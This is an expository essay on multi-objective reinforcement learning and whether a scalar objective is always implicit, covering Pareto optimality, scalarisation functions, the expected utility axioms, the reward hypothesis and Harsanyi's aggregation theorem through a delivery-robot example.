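# Whether agents with several objectives only move the problem of combining them into one

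## Agents with several objectives and the functions that combine them

Reinforcement learning trains artificial agents by reward. At each step, the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a single number, called a scalar reward. Over many trials, it learns to maximize its total reward. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, the agent receives several numbers at each step, one for each thing its designers care about.

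Most work in the field uses the single number. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, made the general case for this with his reward hypothesis, which says that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the exact conditions under which this holds. It also describes the kind of case that makes people doubt it, such as a driverless taxi between an airport and a university that should be safe, punctual and sparing with energy. It is hard to decide how much each of these goals is worth relative to the others. Language models raise the same difficulty. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) lists systems that trade off helpfulness, harmfulness and humour, and one that handles 19 objectives.

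### Policies and objective vectors

A policy is a rule that specifies the agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each action. An agent following a policy receives a series of rewards, and their sum is the return. Designers often discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives *k* steps later by γ^*k*, where γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its average return.

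With a scalar reward, either one of two policies has the higher value or they tie. When an agent has several objectives, the value of a policy is an objective vector, a list with one score for each objective. One policy can score higher than another on one objective and lower on a second, so the scores alone give only a partial ordering of policies.

Take a delivery robot that its owner scores on speed and safety, each from 0 to 10. It has three policies available:

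- A = (10, 0): the robot drives flat out and does not slow down for pedestrians.
- B = (4, 4): it drives at a moderate pace and takes moderate care.
- C = (0, 10): it stops whenever anyone comes near, and its deliveries arrive very late.

One policy Pareto-dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front. Moving from A to B gains 4 points of safety and loses 6 of speed, and moving from B to C gains 6 points of safety and loses 4 of speed. Switching between any two of the three raises one score and lowers the other, so all three are Pareto-optimal. B would dominate a fourth policy with scores (3, 4), because B is equally safe and faster. Pareto-dominance can rule out options like the fourth policy, but it does not determine which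 of A, B and C to choose.

This result depends on the robot committing to one policy. If it instead tosses a fair coin each morning and follows A on heads and C on tails, its average scores are (5, 5), which beats B on both objectives. Alternating between A and C has much the same effect. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with the same structure, where three actions yield (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. An agent that alternates between the first two actions dominates one that always takes the third, provided γ is above 0.5.

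Mixing is unacceptable in some settings. Roijers and colleagues mention medical treatment, where tossing a coin to decide a patient's care may be unethical. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) adds the example of a reservoir whose controller might randomly open the gates and flood the town below. The robot's case is similar, because a good average does not protect a pedestrian who meets the robot on a day when it picks A. From here on, the robot must pick A, B or C and keep to it, unless stated otherwise.

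### Linear weighting and why it never selects B

A scalarisation function is a rule that turns an objective vector into one number, so that the options can be ranked. Much of the literature calls it a utility function. The simplest kind is linear weighting, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. If speed has weight *w* and safety has weight 1 − *w*, with *w* between 0 and 1, then:

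score = *w* × speed + (1 − *w*) × safety

The weights set an exchange rate, which is how much of one objective the agent will give up for one unit of another. At *w* = 0.8, a point of speed counts for 0.8 and a point of safety for 0.2, so the robot will trade up to 4 points of safety for one more point of speed, however safe or unsafe it currently is.

| Weight on speed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Selected |
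|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | C |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A or C |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 | 2 | A |

No other weight gives B the highest score either, so an owner who wants B cannot get it by adjusting the weights. Policy B scores 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*), which is 4 at every weight. Policy A scores 10*w* and policy C scores 10 − 10*w*. These two scores add up to 10, so the larger is always at least 5.

A graph with speed on one axis and safety on the other shows why. The straight line from A to C passes through (5, 5), and B lies below it, in a concave region, or dent, of the Pareto front. No linear weighting favours a solution in such a region. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses this general result to argue against the claim that one reward number suffices. B loses because of its position, not because it is a compromise. If B scored (6, 6), it would lie above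 the line, and any weight on speed between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

Linear weighting suits some problems. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields two minerals, each with a market price per kilo. The prices are the weights, and the weighted sum is the money the mine earns. But they also describe an owner who must choose between two sites that each have one of the minerals and a poorer site that has both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. If the mixed site lies in a dent, as B does, no pair of prices accounts for that preference.

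### Nonlinear rules

Other scalarisation functions do select B. The easiest to state is "maximise the lower score", which gives A 0, B 4 and C 0. This rule has no fixed exchange rate between speed and safety. At B, one more point of speed doesn't improve the result, because the safety score is still 4. At (8, 4), the robot would trade a point of speed for a point of safety, because moving to (7, 5) raises the lower score from 4 to 5.

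The Chebyshev function compares each policy with an ideal point. For each objective, it multiplies the distance between the policy's score and the ideal score by a weight. It then ranks policies by their largest weighted distance, with the smallest ranked first. With an ideal of (10, 10) and weights of 0.5, the largest weighted distance is 5 for policies A and C and 3 for B, so B wins again.

Researchers usually require such functions to be monotonically increasing, meaning that a gain on one objective with no loss on any other never lowers the result. Linear weighting with positive weights meets this condition, and so does taking the lower score. With nonlinear functions, it also matters whether a designer scalarises each run and then averages the results (expected scalarised return, or ESR) or averages each objective over runs and then scalarises the averages (scalarised expected return,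 or SER).

The result from the robot example also holds for trained agents. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, used Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine seeks treasure and loses a point for every step. The more valuable treasures lie farther away. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a concave front. They trained agents with 11 linear weightings, in steps of 0.1, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Linear weighting found only the two solutions at the extremes of the front. The Chebyshev function found three. Pareto Q-learning, an algorithm that learns many policies at once and needs no weights, found nine.

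The geometry predicts the linear result. The Chebyshev result is weaker than the theory allows, because for every Pareto-optimal policy, some set of Chebyshev weights makes it the best. The shortfall therefore reflects the learning algorithm and the coarse grid of weights more than the function. In a second test, however, with three objectives and 64 weightings, Shah and Jeewa found more solutions with linear weighting than with the Chebyshev function. Pareto Q-learning could not handle that larger test.

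### Lotteries and the expected utility axioms

So far each policy has led to known scores. Real choices have uncertain outcomes, and decision theory describes them as lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as "A with probability 0.5, otherwise C".

Lotteries can also measure how strongly an agent prefers one thing to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by that outcome's probability. A lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam therefore has an expected utility of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. If the traveller is indifferent between this lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok, then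 Bangkok also has a utility of 3/4.

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences among lotteries can be represented by the expected value of a utility function if and only if they meet four conditions, the expected utility axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a definite judgement, as when someone is equally happy with an apple and a banana. It differs from having no judgement. For example, some people have no judgement when asked to compare making two more people literate with helping two more people reach the age of sixty.

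Transitivity means that if the agent likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then it likes the first at least as much as the third. This excludes circular preferences.

An agent satisfies independence if mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves its preference between them unchanged. Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with two identical coins. One gives an apple on heads, the other gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers apples to bananas should prefer the apple coin, however the coins are weighted.

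Under the continuity axiom, if an agent ranks three lotteries from best to worst, it finds some mixture of the best and the worst exactly as good as the middle one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) identifies this axiom as the reason a single number is enough to represent the agent's preferences.

Some natural rules for the robot break these axioms. Suppose its owner ranks lotteries by average safety and uses average speed only to settle ties. The owner then ranks C first, B second and A last. A lottery with a 0.4 chance of C and a 0.6 chance of A has an average speed score of 6 and an average safety score of 4. It ties with B on safety and scores higher on speed, so the owner prefers it to B. If the chance of C falls to 0.39, average safety falls to 3.9 and the owner prefers B. No probability makes the owner indifferent between the lottery and B, so continuity fails.

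Suppose the owner wants the highest average speed that keeps average safety at 4 or above. The owner prefers B to A because A breaks the limit. Mixing each half and half with C gives averages of (2, 7) for the mixture with B and (5, 5) for the mixture with A. Both mixtures respect the limit, and the owner now prefers the one with A because it is faster. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints on expected reward can break independence and continuity in this way.

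However, the axioms do not limit an agent to linear weighting of its objectives. The theorem gives each outcome a utility, which may depend on speed and safety in any way. If a robot's utility for each delivery is the lower of its speed and safety scores, and the robot maximises expected utility, it satisfies all four axioms and selects B.

### Where the combining happens

A system that begins with several objectives and ends with one action can combine them in three places.

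Designers can combine the objectives in the reward, before training starts. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual procedure for a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power and a smaller penalty for each period in which farmers go short of water. The agent receives only the total. The engineer trains the agent, watches what it does, and adjusts the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable.

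An agent can also combine its objectives when it acts, by keeping a separate estimate for each objective and applying a scalarisation function to those estimates. Shah and Jeewa's linear and Chebyshev agents worked this way. A public transport system that has to limit both travel time and pollution could do the same, in an example from Roijers and colleagues. If the price of pollution credits changes daily, the system can prepare a set of policies in advance and use each day's price to choose among them.

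The algorithm can also find a set of policies, display the scores of each, and leave the choice to a user, a committee or a government. The robot's owner would see A, B and C side by side and could pick B. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the developer decides what the agent will maximise. People often find it easier to choose among concrete alternatives than to state weights in advance. A planner who cannot put a number on a beautiful view that a new railway line would block may still be able to choose between two finished plans. Roijers and colleagues hold that even then the user is implicitly applying a scalarisation function.

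Does an agent with an objective vector still have a single scalar objective elsewhere in the system, as the relocation objection claims?

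## The objection that an agent which chooses must already have one scalar objective

Richard Sutton made a short version of this objection in 2015, according to *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. After a talk by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley on multi-objective reinforcement learning, he told them that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". The remark fits his reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one reward. If that is true, a problem with several objectives has a single reward that nobody has written down yet.

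Sutton also co-wrote a longer case for scalar rewards with Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021). *Reward is enough* argues that maximising reward could be enough to produce intelligence and all the abilities that go with it. They write that a scalar reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as different trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it.

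Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, stated the objection more precisely in a comment on Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert's *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*. Let V be the objective vector that an agent calculates for an action, and S its scalarisation function. Byrnes asked whether the agent is doing ordinary single-objective reinforcement learning with the objective S(V). For the delivery robot's policy B, V is (4, 4). If S takes the lower score, S(V) is 4, and the robot's single objective is "the lower of speed and safety".

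Byrnes allowed two exceptions, which were also his reasons for liking the approach. A person can inspect V to see how the agent rates an action on each objective, which S(V) does not show, since a result of 4 could come from (4, 4) or from (4, 9). A person can also change S while the agent is running. Byrnes thinks brains do something similar. A plan that involves eating gains points when someone is hungry and loses points when they feel sick.

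Smith and colleagues replied that their agents combine the objectives when selecting an action, not in the reward. They wouldn't call this single-objective learning, but accepted that the choice of label is a question of terminology.

### Three claims inside the objection

People who make the objection often run three claims together:

- Description: some utility function fits the agent's behaviour, because the agent always selects an option to which the function gives the highest number.
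- Mechanism: the agent calculates such a number and uses it to select.
- Trade-offs: somebody, or some process, has to settle how the objectives count against each other before the agent can act.

The mechanism claim can be false while the description and trade-off claims are true. Suppose an engineer programs the robot to discard every policy with a safety score below 3 and run the fastest one left, or the safest policy if none is left. From A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10), the robot discards A and selects B. It never calculates a combined score, so the mechanism claim is false. The description claim is true, because a function that assigns 3 to B, 2 to C and 1 to A predicts the robot's choice from any subset of the three policies. The trade-off claim is also true, because the engineer settled the trade-off by setting the limit at 3. With a limit of 5, the robot would select C.

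A function that fits behaviour may also misrepresent what the agent values. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an employer who interviews candidates in alphabetical order. She hires the first one whose quality is at least 0, or the last one if none is. Candidates a, b, c and d have qualities of −1, −2, 1 and 3. Whichever of them apply, her choices fit the ranking c, d, b, a, which puts c above d and b above a even though she rates d higher than c and a higher than b.

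Training an agent with a reward does not establish the mechanism claim either. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats it as a further assumption that an agent trained to maximise a reward function will adopt it as its own utility function.

Byrnes's S(V) argument is about how an agent works internally, and it is correct for any agent that explicitly applies S. Vamplew and colleagues accept that their agents do this, but reply that it matters where in the agent the step occurs. Agents that compare vectors directly do not apply S. One reply to Byrnes mentions lexicographic agents, which compare actions on the most important objective and turn to the next one only to break a tie, without combining the scores.

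### Choices from one menu and from many

The strength of the description claim depends on which choices the utility function has to fit. Suppose the robot selects B once from the menu {A, B, C}. The lower score fits this choice. So does speed multiplied by safety, which gives B 16 and the others 0, and so do infinitely many other functions. Even a constant function fits if the robot may select any option that ties for best, because all three policies tie. Osborne and Rubinstein require the selected option to be the only best one because, they point out, total indifference would otherwise account for every possible pattern of choice.

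Choices from more menus are more informative. Three policies make four menus with more than one option: the three pairs and the full set. A robot that selects one policy from each menu could behave in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. Only six of these fit a ranking, one for each possible order of A, B and C.

Those six patterns satisfy a condition called property α, and the other 18 violate it. Under property α, an agent that selects an option from a menu still selects that option when any of the other options are removed. When an agent selects exactly one option from each menu of a finite set, its choices fit a ranking if and only if they satisfy this condition.

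The proof constructs the ranking from the robot's choices. Suppose the robot selects B from the full menu {A, B, C}, and selects C from {A, C} once B is removed. The ranking is then B, C, A. Property α guarantees that the robot's other choices agree with this ranking. Because the robot selects B from the full menu, it must also select B from {A, B} and from {B, C}.

Suppose instead that the robot chooses B from the full menu but A from {A, B}. The first choice requires a utility function that gives B a higher number than A, and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function over the three policies fits both.

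If an agent can find several options on a menu equally acceptable, its choices must also satisfy a condition called β to fit a utility function. Under β, if two options are both acceptable on one menu, then on any larger menu containing that menu, either both are acceptable or neither is. Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* proves that choices from all the menus that can be formed from a finite set of options fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy α and β. Together, these conditions are equivalent to the weak axiom of revealed preference. *Extending rational choice behavior* (2017) credits that axiom to Samuelson, α to Chernoff and β to Sen.

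An agent with incomplete preferences can violate β. Suppose a robot prefers policy B to policy A but has no preference between policy C and either of them. When only A and C are available, it accepts both. When B is added, it still accepts C but rejects A, because it prefers B to A. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give A the same number as C, and C the same number as B, yet give B a higher number than A.

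These theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent would choose from every menu. Someone watching a working robot sees only some of the menus it could face and has to guess how it would choose from the rest.

People sometimes violate the conditions even in simple cases. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people online to choose between a camera with 6 megapixels and an average rating of 9.1 and another with 9 megapixels and a rating of 8.3, and 52% chose the second. When the menu also included a third camera, with 7 megapixels and a rating of 8.1, the second camera's share rose to 68%, although the third is worse than the second on both measures. About 1,300 people answered each question. If everyone followed property α, anybody who chose the second camera from three would also choose it from two, so adding a camera could not raise its share.

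Even a full and consistent set of choices shows only how an agent ranks its options. Dean notes that if a utility function fits the choices, so does every other function that ranks the options the same way. If the agent ranks B first, C second and A third, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit as well as 100, 1 and 0, so the choices cannot show whether B is slightly or far better than C.

### Choices among lotteries

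Lotteries can supply this information, as they did for the traveller's three cities. If the robot is indifferent between C and a lottery with a 0.7 chance of B and a 0.3 chance of A, then C is at 0.7 on a scale where A is 0 and B is 1. This rules out both sets of numbers above, because 3, 2, 1 would put C at 0.5, and 100, 1, 0 would put it at 0.01.

The method depends on the four expected utility axioms. If the robot's preferences satisfy them, its utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But an agent can violate the axioms and still always be able to choose. This is true of the owner who ranks lotteries by average safety and then by average speed, whose preferences violate continuity, and of the owner with a minimum for average safety, whose preferences violate independence. Objectors therefore need a reason to accept the axioms beyond the fact that an agent selects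 one action.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains what designers give up by accepting these axioms. Completeness excludes any goal that treats two values, such as happiness and justice, as impossible to compare. Independence excludes some kinds of caution about risk, including the choices many people make in the Allais paradox, where they give up expected money for certainty. Abel and colleagues still consider the reward hypothesis useful, but they want researchers to check whether its conditions suit the goal in question. John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem assumes more than these axioms and reaches a stronger conclusion, that the combined utility must be a weighted sum.

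### Utility over whole histories

A defender of the description claim can deal with any violation by describing the options more finely. Osborne and Rubinstein quote a story from 1957 about a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant who chooses salmon over steak. When the waiter returns to say that fried snails and frog's legs are also available, the diner switches to steak, although he detests both new dishes. No ranking of the four dishes fits his choices. However, he infers from the longer menu that the kitchen is good, so he now expects a better steak. One ranking fits if good steak and poor steak count as different dishes, with salmon between them.

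The diner's beliefs about the kitchen justify this finer description. The robot selects B from the full menu and A from {A, B}, and its choices also fit a ranking if "B when C was available" and "B when C was not available" count as different outcomes. They fit whether or not the robot has a good reason to treat those outcomes differently.

At its limit, this method treats the agent's whole history of observations and actions as the outcome. A utility function can then assign 1 to the actual history and 0 to every other history, so any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses this argument, which it takes from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, using the example of a creature that only twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches highest.

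Rewards allow the same construction. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that any policy specifying one action in each state is optimal if the agent receives +1 for taking that action and −1 for taking any other. Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behaviour, but they intend their own hypothesis to be much stronger. They propose that intelligence would arise from maximising one of many ordinary rewards, such as a cleanliness reward for a kitchen robot.

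Shah used the construction to argue that maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function and not all behaviour is goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but says it overlooks a real connection between the expected utility axioms and goals. The reasoning also applies to the relocation objection. If a twitching creature has a scalar objective in this sense, we can't infer anything about how a multi-objective agent will act from the fact that it has one too.

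A function of only the speed and safety scores does make predictions. If the robot strictly prefers (4, 4) to (10, 0) on Monday, a fixed function of the scores predicts that it will do so again on Tuesday, and one reversal would refute it. A function over whole histories can fit the reversal too, but only after someone has seen it. The description claim is therefore informative but false of some agents if utility may depend only on the scores, while no behaviour could count against it if utility may depend on the whole history.

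### When a scalar reward exists

A reward has to do more than a utility function, because the agent receives it step by step. To work out what this requires, Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a set of preferences among probability distributions over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the distribution it produces always ranks higher in those preferences.

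If these preferences satisfy the four expected utility axioms, some reward function represents them. The designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility from that step, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, and an agent with limited memory may not be able to calculate it.

A Markov reward avoids this problem because it depends only on the latest step. It exists only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible continuations, *h* and *k*, and put the same step *t* before each. The axiom requires this extra step to multiply the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(*t*), between 0 and 1, that is the same for every pair of continuations. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if their utility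 function, with the empty history set at 0, has the form:

utility of *t* followed by *h* = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × utility of *h*

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward for step *t*. The discount γ(*t*) can vary from one kind of step to another, so the theorem covers more than the usual fixed discount.

The rule "maximise the lower score" can violate the fifth axiom when scores build up over time. Suppose that a fast step adds one point of speed, a careful step adds one point of safety, and the utility of a run is the lower of the two totals. A single fast step and a single careful step each have a utility of 0, so the axiom requires their utilities to remain equal when a fast step is added before each. But two fast steps give 2 points of speed and 0 of safety, for a utility of 0, while a fast step followed by a careful step gives 1 point of each, for a utility of 1. No Markov reward represents this goal,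 even though a robot that maximises the expected lower total satisfies the other four axioms.

A designer can solve the problem by including the running total for each objective in what the robot observes, and rewarding it whenever the lower total rises. The reward is then a single number, but the robot has to keep track of both objectives to earn it. Vamplew and colleagues ask why an agent that already has this information should not use it directly.

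*The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that some multi-objective and risk-averse tasks cannot be expressed with a scalar Markov reward. Despite the title, this result is consistent with Bowling and colleagues, who specify when the hypothesis holds and do not argue that every goal meets those conditions. They also discuss other researchers' results showing that vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, and observe that the additional goals violate at least one axiom.

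*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the five-axiom theorem alongside a result from 2021. For every finite environment, some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable is one that no Markov reward can express. For example, suppose the robot passes through two corridors, and its owner wants it to keep left in one and right in the other, in either order. Left-then-right earns more than left-then-left only if keeping right earns more in the second corridor. Right-then-left earns more than right-then-right only if keeping left earns more there. A reward that depends only on the robot's current corridor and side cannot meet both conditions.

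Abel and Ho also argue that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Utility functions with different numbers can represent the same preferences, so the numbers have meaning only through those preferences. If so, S(V) is one way of writing down an agent's preferences, and finding it does not reveal a further goal behind them. They regard this account of how rewards relate to preferences as one option among several, and leave the others to future research.

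### Trade-offs without a single number

An agent can settle every trade-off without a scalar utility function. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* examines an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This preference violates continuity. If the other three axioms hold, and continuity holds among the safe outcomes, representing the agent's preferences takes two numbers. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and compares expected reward only if that probability is the same.

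Suppose the robot's owner ranks avoiding injury to pedestrians above any gain in speed. If the robot had a safe alternative, it would then refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of injury, however much speed it could gain. No scalar function represents these preferences by its expected value. Yet the owner has settled the trade-off between injury and speed as firmly as if she had set an exchange rate of 4 to 1.

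Rules without explicit weights also involve trade-offs. Smith and colleagues accept that anyone designing a multi-objective agent must set some relative scale between the objectives, and they list this as an unsolved problem. Suppose the robot has to choose between B = (4, 4) and a new policy, D = (6, 3). A rule that picks the policy with the higher minimum score selects B, by 4 to 3. If the owner had scored safety out of 20 instead of 10, the scores would be (4, 8) and (6, 6), and the same rule would select D, by 6 to 4.

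## Harsanyi's theorem and the argument for fixed linear weights

The expected utility axioms let an agent combine its objectives in many ways. The delivery robot, for example, could take the lower of its speed and safety scores. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that adding one further condition leaves only a sum with fixed weights. If that condition holds for agents with several objectives, anyone making the relocation objection can specify the form of the scalar objective as well as claim that one exists.

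*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) sets conditions on how someone should judge a society's welfare from its members' preferences. The same mathematics applies to objectives inside one agent. *A fungibility theorem*, a 2013 post on the forum LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the things one person values, such as their own welfare, their family's welfare and the survival of civilisation.

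### The theorem

With objectives in place of individuals, the theorem has three conditions:

- Each objective ranks lotteries in a way that satisfies the expected utility axioms, so a utility function represents each ranking. Call these functions *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on.
- The agent's own ranking of lotteries satisfies the same axioms. Call its utility function *U*.
- The agent respects ex ante Pareto. If one lottery has a higher expected utility than another on every objective, the agent prefers it. "Ex ante" means that the comparison takes place before anyone knows the outcome.

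If at least one lottery is better than another on every objective, there are weights *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, none of them negative and at least one positive, and a constant *b*, such that for every outcome *x*:

*U*(*x*) = *a*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *a*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *b*

We assume for now that the robot's scores are the utilities, so the speed objective values a lottery by its average speed score. The formula is then a linear weighting of speed and safety.

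The signs of the weights depend on the exact Pareto condition. Mongin (1994) explains in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* that every weight is positive if the agent must also prefer any lottery that is better on one objective and equal on the others. Harsanyi's original condition required only that the agent be indifferent between two lotteries when every individual is, and he noted that ruling out negative weights takes a further postulate.

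For example, suppose the robot's only possible outcomes are A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10). The lower of the two scores then equals the weighted sum 20 − 2 × speed − 2 × safety, which is 0 for A, 4 for B and 0 for C. But the weights are negative, so a robot with this utility function prefers some lotteries that are worse on both objectives.

### The coin flip against B

An owner who wants B can see the conflict without the full theorem. Suppose she prefers B to both A and C. Getting B for certain is the same as a coin flip with B on both sides. By independence, replacing B with A on heads makes the lottery worse in her ranking, and then replacing B with C on tails makes it worse again. She must therefore prefer B to a coin flip between A and C. But that coin flip averages (5, 5) and B gives (4, 4), so ex ante Pareto requires the opposite preference.

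This argument applies even to a robot that must pick one policy and keep to it, because the argument is about what the owner would prefer if the lottery were available.

Which condition she breaks depends on when she scalarises. If she takes the lower score of each run and then averages (ESR), the coin flip is worth 0, since one score is 0 whichever way the coin lands. B is worth 4, so she prefers B, which keeps independence but breaks ex ante Pareto. If she averages each objective first and then takes the lower average (SER), the coin flip is worth 5. She then prefers it to B, as ex ante Pareto requires, but breaks independence, because A and C are each worth 0 and a mixture of them is worth 5.

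*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that acts for all of humanity. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. According to the post, an AI that satisfies the expected utility axioms but doesn't maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities could make a choice that is worse for everyone. In the discussion below the post, the author considers adding a rule that the AI must take any option that is best for everyone. That would be an improvement, but the AI would then violate the axioms.

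### Why the theorem holds

One proof uses the geometry of expected values:

1. Take any two lotteries *p* and *q*. For each objective, record how much higher the expected utility of *p* is than that of *q*. As a last entry, record how much higher the agent's own expected utility is for *q* than for *p*. With two objectives, each pair of lotteries gives a point in three dimensions.
2. The set of all these points is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. This is because mixing lotteries averages their expected utilities.
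3. No point in the set has all its entries positive. Such a point would come from a lottery *p* that is better than *q* on every objective but that the agent ranks below *q*, which ex ante Pareto forbids.
4. The points whose entries are all positive form another convex set. The separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat surface between any two convex sets that do not overlap. The direction of this surface gives one constant for each entry, none negative and not all zero. If we multiply each entry of a point in the first set by its constant and add the results, the total is never above 0.
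5. Swapping *p* and *q* reverses the sign of every entry, so the total is never below 0 either. It is therefore always exactly 0. This means that the difference in the agent's utility, multiplied by its constant, equals the weighted sum of the differences on the objectives. Dividing by the agent's constant gives the weights.

The last step would fail if the agent's constant were 0. In the robot example, the constant cannot be 0 because the coin flip is better than B on both objectives, which makes the weighted sum of those differences greater than 0.

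*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof without geometry, using an example in which two people receive fruit. The same proof works for the robot. Suppose a delivery could have any pair of scores, and let *U* be 1 for (10, 10) and 0 for (0, 0). One coin flip gives (10, 10) on heads and (0, 0) on tails, and another gives A on heads and C on tails. Both average 5 on speed and 5 on safety, so the robot must be indifferent between them. The utilities of A and C therefore add up to 1.

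For speed alone, a certain score of 4 is as good as a 0.4 chance of 10. A delivery at (4, 0) is therefore worth 0.4 times the utility of A, and one at (0, 4) is worth 0.4 times the utility of C, which add up to 0.4. A coin flip between B and (0, 0) again has the same averages as one between (4, 0) and (0, 4), so B must be worth 0.4. The coin flip between A and C is worth 0.5, whatever weight the robot puts on speed.

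This proof relies on outcomes such as (10, 10) that the robot can't reach. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi's own proof relied on the same assumption, which he stated only in 1992. They consider it harmless in ethics, because ethicists can discuss situations that are merely possible. The geometric proof doesn't need this assumption.

### The version for policies

Harsanyi assumed that the agent already satisfies the expected utility axioms. Stuart Armstrong posted a result that does not need this assumption, and *A fungibility theorem* restates it. The result starts with a set of policies and, for each objective, a function that gives the value of every policy. The set must allow mixing, which means that for any two policies and any probability, some policy's value on every objective is exactly the corresponding weighted average of the two policies' values. An agent meets this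 requirement if it can choose between two policies at random before it starts and then follow the one selected.

Under this condition, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, with nonnegative weights that are not all zero. The proof again separates two convex sets, the objective vectors that the agent can reach and the vectors that are better than the chosen policy on every objective. The sets do not overlap because the chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, so a hyperplane separates them, and the vector perpendicular to it gives the weights.

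With mixing, the averages the robot can reach fill a triangle with corners A, B and C. The Pareto front is the edge from A to C. Equal weights give 5 to every point on that edge and 4 to B, which is no longer Pareto-optimal.

Some Pareto-optimal policies need a weight of zero. Suppose the robot could reach any scores for which speed² + safety² is at most 100. The policy that scores 6 on speed and 8 on safety has the highest weighted sum when the weights are in the ratio 6 to 8, but the policy that scores 10 on speed and 0 on safety has the highest sum only if safety has no weight.

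*A fungibility theorem* presents the result as a reason to become an optimiser. If an agent's policy is not Pareto-optimal, the agent could get more of what it values, without sacrificing any of its values, by maximising some weighted sum of them. The ratio of two weights then gives the rate at which it should trade one value for the other.

However, the theorem derives weights from a policy, and those weights may not help to find the policy in the first place. In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, Diffractor describes the collective utility function as an after-the-fact interpretation, with each player's importance worked out from the outcome. In the comments on *A fungibility theorem*, one critic considers two people who use a bargaining rule to reach a compromise. They could derive weights from the compromise, program an AI with those weights and have it calculate the same compromise.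 The critic asks why they wouldn't program the AI with the bargaining rule instead. The weights needed to match the rule's choices might also change with the available options.

Because the robot's front is straight, the coin flip is optimal only under equal weights, but under those weights A, C and every mixture of them tie. An owner who wants (5, 5) and not (10, 0) therefore cannot express that preference by adjusting the weights.

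### What the theorem does not determine

The theorem guarantees that weights exist but does not determine them, so someone still has to decide how much safety counts against speed. A robot that always picks A and one that always picks C can both satisfy every condition, although one behaves recklessly and the other barely delivers anything.

The weights are not always unique. If the robot can choose only between A, C and mixtures of the two, its expected scores for speed and safety always add up to 10. Weights of 0.8 on speed and 0.2 on safety put A ahead of C by 6 points. Weights of 0.6 on speed and 0 on safety give the same gap, so no choice among these lotteries could show which pair the robot uses.

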